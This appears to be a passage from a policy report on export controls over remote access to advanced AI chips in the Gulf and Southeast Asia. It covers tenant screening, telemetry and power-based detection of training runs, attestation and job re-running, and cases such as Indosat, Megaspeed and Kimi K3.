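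Applicants connected with the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Entity List, may need different treatment. A researcher who took a doctorate there and now works full time for the Gulf university can have an account unless the university's chip licence forbids it, because the listing does not extend to the institute's graduates. A student who is still enrolled at Harbin, receives a stipend from it and is visiting for six months may well be computing for the institute. The export control office should find out what the student's thesis is about and who will own the results before it approves anything.

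The procedure catches undeclared guests and people whose funding doesn't match their project. It misses a researcher who leaves a second affiliation off the form. Publications can expose this later, because academics usually list all their affiliations on a paper, but by then the job has run. It also misses an approved user who runs a colleague's program as a favour. The centre could notice if the account suddenly used ten times its normal hours, but a researcher's own work can cause the same jump before a conference deadline.

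### Screening by nationality

A computing centre could skip these questions and refuse anyone with a Chinese passport. The objection is that this treats people as suspects because of where they were born and fails to identify the right people. American universities let Chinese graduate students run jobs on clusters with the same chips, and the November rule has no nationality test.

A passport is poor evidence of whom a user is working for. Suppose a cluster has 600 users, 90 of them Chinese citizens, and that three users, two Chinese and one Italian, are secretly running jobs for a laboratory in China. Banning Chinese citizens would stop two of the three but also exclude 88 innocent people. Now suppose the centre instead asks all 600 users about their current posts, enrolment and funding, and 25 declare a tie to a Chinese institution. If those 25 include the Italian and one of the two Chinese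 users, the centre has also found two of the three, and it interviews 23 innocent people rather than excluding 88. The main weakness of this method is that the guilty users may lie.

Defenders of nationality screening reply that a passport is harder to fake than an answer on a form. They also point to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges Chinese citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. Even an honest researcher with parents in China may be open to pressure that a French colleague would not face. This risk justifies care over who can copy the weights of a valuable model or administer the whole cluster. It is a much weaker reason to deny someone an ordinary account with a fixed budget of hours, because pressure on that person could yield at most a few chips' worth of computing, which a state could also get by renting it or paying someone of another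 nationality.

Location is sometimes a better test than either. The January 2026 list of remote users includes anyone located in China, so it would cover a French engineer working from Shanghai but not a Chinese engineer in Riyadh working for a Saudi company. The pending Senate bill is less clear. IAPS reports that it covers any "person subject to the jurisdiction" of China, which BIS might interpret to include Chinese citizens living abroad.

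When a university decides whom to admit to a cluster, an applicant's current affiliation is more informative than their nationality, which is at most a reason to ask a further question. But if the university's licence restricts access by Chinese nationals, it must apply that condition to both the Harbin graduate and a Chinese citizen who has lived in Riyadh since childhood.

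## Establishing what the chips are computing

A cloud provider may not know whether it needs an export licence even if it knows who its customer is. Suppose a Chinese online retailer rents 2,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi to recommend products to its shoppers. The remote access rule exempts such recommender systems, so the provider needs no licence. If the retailer then uses 800 of the chips to train a language model, those 800 alone are enough to require one, even though the customer's name, owners and invoices haven't changed.

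An approved tenant may also be working for someone else. A Dubai consultancy with Emirati owners could pass every ownership check and then train a model that a client in Beijing has ordered and will own. Monitoring the chips may show the provider that the consultancy is training a model, but not who ordered it, because the chips do the same arithmetic for any client.

### What an operator can see without reading the data

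Providers record how many chips each tenant uses and for how long so that they can bill for them. They also measure power use, temperature and network traffic to keep the machines running. They can do this without opening a tenant's files, and the readings give a fair idea of whether the tenant is training a large model, fine-tuning one (training an existing model further on a smaller dataset) or running inference.

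| Signal | Large training run | Fine-tuning | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Hundreds of thousands or more | From a few to tens of thousands | Rise and fall with the number of users |
| Linked chips | Hundreds or thousands working as one | Often one server, sometimes dozens | Many separate groups, each big enough to hold the model |
| Power draw | High, with a regular dip about once a second | Similar, but for a shorter time | Irregular, and lower when users are asleep |
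| Outside traffic | Data in at the start, very large files out | Less data in, a model file out | Small messages in both directions all day |
| Job length | Weeks or months | Hours or days | No planned end |

The number of linked chips is probably the best single clue to what they are computing. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) explains that chips used for training have to stay synchronised within strict time limits, whereas an operator can run many independent copies of a model for inference. A tenant that insists on 1,000 chips on one fast internal network therefore probably wants to train a model. Steady use of the chips near their top speed and particular patterns of data exchange between them are also signs of a very large training run, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2025).

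Chip-hours are most useful for testing what a tenant has said about its work. A common rule of thumb for training a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to learn from it. The team in Beijing that rented 512 H100s for two weeks to adapt a model with 70 billion parameters might tell the provider that it has 5 billion tokens of data. The job would then need 6 × 70 billion × 5 billion, or 2.1 × 10²¹, operations. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately, and a well-run job might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, the 512 chips would finish in about three hours, but the team has paid for 336 hours.

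There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed runs or dozens of experiments with different settings. But the provider has a specific question to ask the customer, based only on its own invoice and simple arithmetic.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a version of this for a whole data centre, called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of workloads and shows that a large enough share of the available chip-hours went to something other than a large training run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the weakness of billing records is that they cover only one provider.

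Some legitimate workloads can also be mistaken for something else. A company that has a model label millions of documents overnight uses a lot of power without any users sending requests, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) warns that such bulk inference may have a rhythm like training's. Recommender systems are a harder problem because companies have to train them too, so a provider that correctly detects training has not ruled out the exemption. Many recommenders keep enormous tables of users and products in memory and do little arithmetic on each entry, which might show up in the readings, but newer ones increasingly resemble language models. None of the experiments described below tried to distinguish training a recommender from training a language model.

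Tenants and operators can also disguise one kind of workload as another.

### What researchers tested in 2026

Proposals for checking workloads came well before tests of whether the checks withstand evasion. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI developers save snapshots of a model during training so that inspectors could check the run afterwards. In 2024 Lennart Heim and co-authors proposed that cloud companies act as record keepers, verifiers and sometimes enforcers of AI rules, which they can do only if they can recognise a training run on their own machines. As late as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said no one had shown that workload classifiers stay accurate when someone deliberately tries to evade them. Several teams have since tested this, between June and November.

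*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the sensors built into Nvidia's chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead used a current probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe to look for work that differed from what an operator had declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a power meter on an entire data centre.

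| Study | Hardware | Material | Main result | When someone was hiding training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs together | 1,404 runs of roughly 150 workloads, 421 of the runs disguised | 98.2% accuracy over the whole collection | 92.2% on average for unfamiliar disguises, 43–87% for the hardest |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 930 ordinary recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, 680 disguised ones | 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not seen | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
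| Kimpson | One H200 | 62 runs lasting 23.4 hours, using one small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | Found all 188 hidden episodes |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | 200 five-minute traces of each kind per test | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | The best disguise hid 73% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs were found within a day |

#### Sensors inside the chip

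Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They fed these to a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of several hundred decision trees. Over five rounds, they invented new ways to disguise jobs and retrained the classifier on them. In the last round, they designed the disguises knowing exactly how the classifier worked, which produced the lowest figures in the table. Jobs spread over several GPUs were harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of them.

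The classifier also worked on GPU models it had not been trained on. When trained on eight models and tested on the ninth, it was more than 99 per cent accurate every time. This is encouraging for verification in the Gulf, although the GB300 was not among the nine.

The method works only if the readings have not been falsified. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant does not control the server's operating system. This is reasonable when the provider manages the software, but a tenant with bare-metal servers does control the operating system. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the data centre's owner controls the software that reports the readings, so an owner with something to hide can falsify them.

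#### A probe on the power cable

An inspector who measures a chip's current with their own probe does not have to trust the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current ten million times a second in five-second recordings. They could recognise training mainly by the regular dips in power when the chip pauses its heavy arithmetic to update the model's parameters. Attempts to disguise training reduced its speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a developer who used them would need considerably more chip time for the same job. The only training they recorded was fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that an inspector can recognise fine-tuning but not how to distinguish it from training a new model.

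Kimpson's method needs no examples of forbidden work. The inspector records the chip during the activities the operator has declared, which in the test were idling and two stages of answering requests, and software then flags anything that looks different. An alarm therefore indicates undeclared work, which may not be training. In the test, ordinary scientific computing that was missing from the declaration kept the alarm on 99.8 per cent of the time.

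The monitor's reliability depends on the quality of those first recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them altogether, the alarm sounded almost continuously while the chip was idle, so an inspector would have noticed the mistake. But when idling was missing only from the recordings used to show the software what normal work looks like, and still present in those used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. It also stayed silent during declared work, so it would have seemed to an inspector to be working properly. Kimpson's remedy is to run known training from time to time, preferably training that closely resembles the declared work, and check that the alarm goes off.

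Probes raise a confidentiality problem that slow sensor readings mostly avoid. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals to recover the design and even the parameters of neural networks. A company would therefore have good reason to object to a foreign government recording its chips ten million times a second. But the classifier worked nearly as well when the researchers reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 39,000 samples a second. An inspector could limit the exposure further by having the probe calculate a few dozen summary figures and then delete the recording.

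#### A meter on the building

During training, a large cluster alternates between computing and exchanging results, roughly once a second, and its power use rises and falls in step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's software tracks that rhythm even when it drifts. The power meter only needs to take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. In small training tests on a real A100, the methods of disguising training that worked best against the simulated meter required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

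These detection rates come from a simulated data centre, and its model of inference has not been checked against measurements from a real one. The main job in the simulation also made up 90 per cent of the computing load. In a shared Gulf data centre, a tenant could reach the remote access threshold with well under 1 per cent of the chips. Its pattern of activity would be hidden by that of the other tenants, so the inspector would need meters on that tenant's racks.

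#### Using these methods in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh

None of the tests on real hardware used more than eight GPUs at once, and even a low error rate would produce many errors in a big data centre. If each chip caused one false alarm every 8.8 hours, as in Kimpson's test, 35,000 chips would cause nearly 4,000 an hour. One tenant's 200 GB300s alone would cause about 23 an hour. However, an inspector could ignore alarms that didn't occur on many linked chips at once.

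The same problem affects a classifier that sorts jobs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier identified about 99 per cent of real training but mislabelled about 3 per cent of other work as training. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 jobs that tenants have declared as inference, and ten are really training. At those rates the software would probably flag all ten, along with about 30 jobs that were not training, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. That's tolerable if a flag leads to a call to the tenant, but not if it leads straight to a penalty. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors must investigate but which does not establish a violation.

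Host governments have their own objection to external probes, which require physical access and, Gargiulo and Kulp expect, continuous on-site monitoring by the regulator. G42's customers may include Emirati ministries, and Washington could use a probe on a ministry's racks to see when the ministry was busy. The UAE could reasonably limit probes to racks that serve Chinese-headquartered tenants, but the operator could then move undeclared work to the other racks. As a compromise, an Emirati regulator could monitor the whole site and pass on only the alarms. BIS would have to trust that regulator, or at least be able to test its equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) suggests using security cameras, which data centres already have, to deter tampering with such equipment.

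An operator could also limit what a tenant can do. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into small pods with slow outside connections, so that the pods cannot exchange results fast enough to train together. For the Beijing team's model, each exchange over a one-gigabit line could take about 19 minutes, as long as downloading the finished model, while a normal training step takes seconds. The slow connections would hardly affect a tenant that needs only inference. But a tenant could still fine-tune a model inside a single pod, and developers are getting better at training across scattered clusters, which Baker and colleagues describe as a growing difficulty for inspectors.

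### Stronger evidence from the chip or the job itself

The signals above are circumstantial. For firmer evidence, an inspector can ask for signed logs from the chip, a cryptographic statement from the chip about its software (remote attestation), or permission to repeat part of the job, though each of these requires trusting someone.

| Method | What the inspector must trust | Maturity in late 2026 | Who could hold the records |
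|---|---|---|---|
| Signed logs | The chip maker's keys and firmware, and the path from sensor to signature | The parts exist, but not the secure monitoring firmware | Operator or host regulator, with fingerprints at BIS |
| Remote attestation | The chip maker, and whoever reviewed the approved program | In commercial use to protect customers' data; using it to check export terms is a proposal | Operator holds the statements, reviewer holds the code |
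| Partial re-running | The computers that repeat the job, and the completeness of the declaration | A research proposal | Tenant holds the files, inspector holds fingerprints |

#### Signed logs

The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would read the sensors every second and log each reading with the chip's identity, the time and a number supplied by the inspector. The chip would sign the whole log entry with a secret key in its hardware, as it does in the location tests. Altering an entry would invalidate its signature, and deleting entries would leave a gap in the log.

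A valid signature proves only which chip signed the entry. If someone has changed the firmware, the chip will sign false readings too. Rahman and Tajdari therefore list three requirements: a protected path from the sensors, signatures that stop anyone from substituting or reusing readings, and a check at start-up that the monitoring software is genuine. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), firmware that meets these requirements does not exist yet. Nvidia would have to build it, and has little commercial reason to unless BIS requires it or large customers ask for it.

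The logs would be easy to store. Nine readings a second from each of 35,000 chips, at four bytes a reading, come to about 110 gigabytes a day, which fits on a portable drive. Agreeing on who keeps the logs is harder. American officials might want them in Washington, while a host government would see a second-by-second record of its national computing centre as sensitive. The operator could instead keep the logs in Abu Dhabi and send BIS a hash of each day's file. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and an altered file produces a different one. The hash would not reveal what was in the log, but if BIS later asked for the log of a particular rack on a particular day, it could tell whether the operator had edited it since. The operator or the host government could still refuse to hand the log over, and BIS would then have to decide whether the refusal justified withholding the next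 shipment.

#### Remote attestation

When a protected server starts, it hashes each piece of software it loads. A secure part of the processor signs the hashes in reply to an inspector's challenge, much as a GPU does to prove its identity, and the inspector compares them with a list of approved programs. If they match, the server loaded exactly those programs. O'Gara and colleagues describe proposals to measure AI training by using this technique inside a trusted execution environment, a secure area of the hardware.

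Attestation could help with the recommender exemption. The Chinese retailer could show its program to an independent laboratory, which would confirm that the program only recommends products and publish its hash. The provider would then allow only that program to run on the 2,000 chips. The provider would never see the code or the shoppers' data, so this arrangement protects trade secrets better than an ordinary inspection.

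A practical drawback of having a laboratory approve software by its hash is that online retailers change their software constantly, and every change produces a new hash and requires another review. The retailer could avoid this by having the laboratory approve a general-purpose program that runs whatever model it receives, but then the provider could learn almost nothing about the model from the hash. The laboratory would have to approve something in between, such as a fixed program that accepts new data but blocks changes to the type of model.

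Chinese tenants may also distrust a system whose keys belong to an American company, particularly one that answers to the US government, and some would rather rent elsewhere. A provider that required attestation would therefore lose revenue, so it is unlikely to require it unless its competitors have to do the same.

Cloud companies sell attestation mainly to customers who want assurance that the provider cannot read their data. The encryption that comes with it also makes it harder for the provider to see what a tenant is computing. A Gulf operator that offers this service to a Chinese tenant without limiting the list of approved programs will know less about the tenant's work than it did without the service.

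#### Re-running part of a job

Shavit's 2023 idea survives in later proposals as partial re-running. For the team in Beijing, it would work as follows:

1. During its 336-hour run, the team saves a snapshot of the model every hour, along with the program, the order of the training data and the random numbers it used.
2. It sends the inspector a hash of each snapshot at the time, so it cannot invent a different history later.
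3. When the run ends, the inspector picks some of the hours at random.
4. The team delivers the files for those hours to a data centre that both sides trust.
5. The inspector starts from one snapshot, repeats the hour of training and compares the result with the next snapshot. Small differences are normal, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways.

Matching results are evidence that the declared training happened. Repeating 20 hours would take 10,240 chip-hours, about 6 per cent of the original job, and cost roughly $31,000 at $3 per chip-hour. If the team had invented 34 of the 336 hours, the inspector would have an 89 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. Repeating only ten hours would lower that chance to 66 per cent.

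The snapshots are the model itself, so companies will object to this method most strongly. A Chinese developer would be handing its main asset to a building where American officials have influence. Scher and Thiergart propose using a mutually trusted data centre. In practice, an Emirati body might run a small cluster in Abu Dhabi, with no outside connection, under rules both sides have accepted. The cluster would report only whether the results matched and then delete the files. This would also suit a host government that does not want tenants' data to leave the country. Re-running inference is even more sensitive, because the inspector would need real users' questions. The tenant could offer test questions instead, but then the tenant would be choosing what the inspector checks.

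A successful re-run shows that the declared job took place but leaves open what else the chips did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham worked out how much hidden computing a power meter could rule out. Leaving aside a smaller term for cooling and other overheads, and provided that the hidden work fits into the machine's spare time, their limit is:

hidden share = declared share × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

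Both shares are fractions of the machine's full capacity. Suppose the declared work uses half the capacity and each of its operations uses between 0.9 and 1.1 units of energy, while a hidden operation could use as little as 0.5. The hidden share could then be as much as 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 20 per cent. The meter reading is consistent with that much undeclared work because the inspector does not know exactly how much energy the declared work used.

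On real A100s, the researchers found that power readings alone could not exclude hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.) That limit is deliberately cautious, but the researchers did construct a schedule that hid 41 per cent. The limit fell to 5.9 per cent when the inspector could also repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions and the operator faced other restrictions.

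That is a large improvement, but it's still too coarse for the November rule. If the same percentage applied to 35,000 GB300s, it would leave room for about 2,065 chips' worth of undeclared work, ten times the number of chips that a Chinese-headquartered tenant can use before the provider needs a licence. The inspector would have to apply the method to a small group of racks or combine it with records of the data entering and leaving the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that would capture traffic on the data centre's outside connection for later verification. An undeclared job's data and results would create traffic that matched nothing in the declaration.

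Such a gateway could also help with the Dubai consultancy, which might have declared its training run fully and truthfully. A re-run would confirm that the consultancy trained the model it declared, but not who the model was for. To find out that the client was in Beijing, the provider would have to trace the finished model to its recipient and ask who paid the consultancy.

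## How Chinese use of chips elsewhere came to light

The best-documented case of a Chinese company renting advanced AI chips abroad involves chips in Indonesia. It became public because people who knew about the contract talked to the *Wall Street Journal*. Other cases in Southeast Asia came to light through leaks, public records and government investigations. Renting works the same way in the Gulf, so these cases suggest which records an investigator there should ask for first.

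### Thirty-two racks in Jakarta

The *Journal* identified almost every company in the Indonesian deal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres sold 32 GB200 racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. Indosat had installed them in Jakarta by October 2025. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, uses the chips.

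Indosat ordered the racks only after Aivres had found it a customer, INF Tech. INF Tech's founder, a US citizen born in China, also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Fudan representatives reportedly attended the negotiations, although INF Tech signed the contract. A basic know-your-customer check would have identified INF Tech as Chinese but might have missed Fudan's involvement.

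Lawyers considered the deal legal. Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan were not on the Entity List, the company receiving the chips was Indonesian, and BIS did not regulate rental. BIS could perhaps have argued that the sale needed a licence because Indosat bought the chips "for" a Chinese-headquartered customer. Aivres is an American company that does not disclose its ownership. Some people claim that Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US blacklist, owns part of it, but a partial stake would not by itself have stopped Aivres from selling servers to Indonesia.

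INF Tech, Indosat and Nvidia did not dispute the rental in their replies to the *Journal*, so the main facts do not depend only on unnamed sources. INF Tech said it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said foreign customers go through the same regulation whether they are American or Chinese. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received any chips. What INF Tech runs on the chips is still not public.

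The racks have an aggregate TPP of 2,304 × 40,000, or 92 million. That is 7.7 times the threshold in the remote access rule of November 2026.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that uses public records to trace illicit trade, cites press reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia. At the roughly $43,000 per chip that Indosat paid, $4.6 billion would buy about 106,000 chips.

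US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that the company is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to chips. News reports often conflate the two, but before November 2026 only diversion was unlawful.

#### How the investigation became public

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, after what it calls "proactive monitoring of potential sensitive semiconductor diversion". In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

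This timeline comes from a joint statement that the two departments issued in November 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned amid reports of a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive. The Straits Times reported the statement in *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* had first made the investigation public in October 2025, at least nine months after the Commerce Department began investigating. That article drew on more than half a dozen current and former officials and other people familiar with the companies.

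A letter that month from Senator Cotton's office repeated press reports that Megaspeed had accounted for nearly 2 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide data centre sales in a year, though its offices in Malaysia and Singapore were almost empty. The letter also repeated reports that the chips had passed through a subsidiary of Inspur, which also allegedly owns part of Aivres. According to the letter, Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia once Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down on smuggling. The joint statement suggests a simpler explanation, that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

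#### What the physical evidence suggests

American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre, according to the letter. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed's Malaysian sites held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. Neither finding is evidence of hosted use, because a data centre can't rent out chips that are boxed or missing. The boxed chips may have been awaiting installation or resale. The shortfall is better evidence of diversion, though some of the missing chips could have been at other sites.

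The Indonesian evidence is disputed. An unnamed senior official said that police had carried out a search at the FBI's request and found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no GPUs (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). The official also said that investigators believed much of Megaspeed's hardware had gone to China through Indonesia, possibly by private jet. The next day, Indonesia's police chief confirmed the FBI's request but said that no search had taken place (Yunizar, 2026, *Kapolri Suyudi Akui Ada Permintaan FBI, tapi Tepis Kabar Penggeledahan Kantor Megaspeed*). Officers may have looked around the premises without a formal search, but neither article reports this. The empty racks are weak evidence until the police publish a record.

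#### Whether Megaspeed broke the law

If Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China without a licence, it broke US export law. If it only rented them out, it probably did not, unless it was really headquartered in China. In that case, the 2023 headquarters requirement applied to its purchases. According to the senator's letter, its executives were mostly based in China and its chief executive lived in Shanghai. C4ADS examined the chain of ownership and concluded only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

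No court has ruled on any of this. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and they are still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has announced an audit of its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Even an honest audit would not establish who used the chips.

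In late November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS based the decision on a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion and did not say that any had occurred. Such a decision shows that officials are worried, but it can rest on much less evidence than a conviction. One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

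### Kimi K3 and the mapping of Chinese rentals

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In a post on X on 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips. He added that the company had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

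Kratsios did not name the party in Thailand, so the public does not know who bought the chips there, who ran them or how many there were. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation.

Kratsios said Moonshot had broken US export rules. Acquiring GB300 servers for use in China without a licence would break those rules, but renting the Thai chips was probably lawful in July unless their owner was headquartered in China. Trump administration officials had already been examining whether companies were shipping advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

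A model's quality is also a poor guide to the number of chips used to develop it. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation as well, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's, in this case Anthropic's Fable. A company that distils a rival's model can get a strong result with less computing of its own. Kimi K3's scores were a reason to look for hidden chips, but officials couldn't infer from the scores how many to expect.

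A few days after the post, BIS's enforcement staff began a review of how Chinese AI companies reach Nvidia chips overseas. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, relays Bloomberg's report of 7 August that the staff were listing countries with black markets that move chips into China and, in a separate list, countries hosting chips that Chinese companies use remotely, even though such use was legal.

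The second list was unusual work for an enforcement office. It was also overdue, because officials could not judge the effect of a rule on remote access without knowing where the rentals were. The Commerce Department had earlier shelved its own draft rules, including one to limit sales to Malaysia and Thailand. The remote access rule followed in November and added licence requirements for five countries. All of them except Brazil feature in the Indosat, Megaspeed or Kimi K3 cases.

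### Public records and the C4ADS study

On 9 September 2026, C4ADS published a study of how restricted Nvidia chips reach users in China. It used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records.

| Source | What C4ADS found | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese procurement contracts | At least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, bought by universities and research institutes | July 2025 to January 2026 |
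| Trade data | 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China | 2023 to 2025 |
| Company records | Megaspeed's web of owners, with possible Chinese ties | Imports from 2022 to 2025 |

The university purchases are easy to overlook because buyers often include a few GPUs in a large order for many products, and the seller is often a regional reseller with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes a state telecommunications institute that awarded a contract for four A100s as part of a "refined communications management platform". The titles of such contracts don't mention the chips, so an analyst has to read the equipment list to find them.

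The quantities C4ADS found are tiny. Fifty-six chips would not fill one of Indosat's racks, and the 50 shipments average $268,000 each, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. Megaspeed's imports were worth more than 300 times as much as all 50 combined. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it counted only chips named in the documents and read only about six months of procurement records. That is very likely right, but the study doesn't show by how much.

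Awarding a contract also does not prove that the chips arrived, and one of C4ADS's examples, from Shanghai Maritime University, is a tender that had not yet led to an award. A reseller might supply A100s that entered China before the controls began in October 2022. Two of the four published examples list no restricted GPUs. One is for networking equipment and other hardware, and the other is for a facial recognition server.

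Reviews of larger collections of records have found the same pattern. In 2024, C4ADS worked with *The New York Times* on a review of over 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers. Costello (2026), of the business intelligence company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records and traced 374 companies involved in supplying Nvidia chips. Many of the notices named the chips openly. WireScreen also found that Tsinghua University had awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s between November 2025 and May 2026.

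This is good evidence of demand in China, including from the armed forces, but nearly all of it concerns purchases. A rental like INF Tech's leaves only an ordinary import record in Indonesia, because the chips are not shipped on to China. If a private company signs the contract, no Chinese public body has to publish a tender either. Public records are more useful when a state institution rents, because a tender might specify where the servers should be, or at least lead an investigator to the winning provider. OECD's *Chinese Military-Affiliated Institutions Seek Advanced Nvidia AI Chips Despite Export Controls* (2026) describes defence-linked universities that sought to "acquire or rent" such chips.

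### Scientific papers that name controlled chips

Researchers often state in a paper's methods section which chips they used, so that others can repeat the work. When a team at a Chinese university writes that it trained a model on eight H100s, the paper provides evidence of use without any need for customs or cloud provider records. The evidence is fairly strong, because researchers have little reason to claim chips they didn't use.

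Chinese researchers seldom say in their papers where the chips they used were located. Eight H100s mentioned in a paper might be smuggled chips in Shenzhen, rented chips in Singapore, or part of a cluster at a foreign co-author's university. Readers can sometimes narrow this down from the acknowledgements, which may mention a computing centre or a grant of cloud credits. A co-author's address is weaker evidence, because the co-author may have contributed only ideas.

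The chip model and the date also matter. An A100 may have entered China before the controls began, and Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market. A paper from late 2026 that mentions H200s may also describe a lawful purchase, since BIS can now license them. The United States has not allowed the sale of GB200s or GB300s to Chinese companies, so a Chinese team that reports using one has rented it, borrowed it from a foreign partner or obtained it unlawfully.

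No one appears to have systematically counted the Chinese papers that name controlled chips. One obstacle is that authors disclose little about their hardware, which Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* finds is true of AI development generally. Suppose that out of 10,000 papers from Chinese institutions, 1,000 name an H100, 3,000 name only other hardware and 6,000 name none. The share that used H100s could then be anywhere from 10 to 70 per cent. The trend over time would be no more reliable, because authors may stop naming sensitive chips when controls tighten, which would lower the count even if use did not fall.

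A count of papers could still be useful, mainly for finding individual papers to follow up, if it recorded the chip, the date, every affiliation and any computing centre named in each paper. An investigator could then ask the named centre for the project's account records, which should show who logged in and how many hours they used.

### How much computing Chinese companies rent abroad

The best available estimate of Chinese access to restricted chips concerns smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China, with a median of 660,000. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different plausible values for each uncertain input. The inputs come from indictments and investigative reporting, so the result depends heavily on assumptions about undiscovered cases.

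No comparable estimate seems to exist for rental. The Indosat case gives a minimum of about 5,800 H100-equivalents, measured by TPP, if INF Tech uses all the racks. Adding other cases quickly becomes guesswork. If Megaspeed bought 106,000 chips and 30,000 are missing from its data centres, 76,000 remain. Chinese customers would have had 7,600 of those if they rented a tenth, and about 68,000 if they rented nine-tenths. Choosing between those figures would require data from Megaspeed's customer accounts.

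The short seller Culper Research alleged that Chinese demand, through illegal diversion and Southeast Asian intermediaries, drove more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal year 2026, according to Benzinga. It also alleged that Alibaba secretly finances Megaspeed. Culper had a financial interest in reporting a large number, because short sellers profit when a company's share price falls. Its figure also combines smuggled chips with those that stayed abroad, so it cannot be used to estimate rentals.

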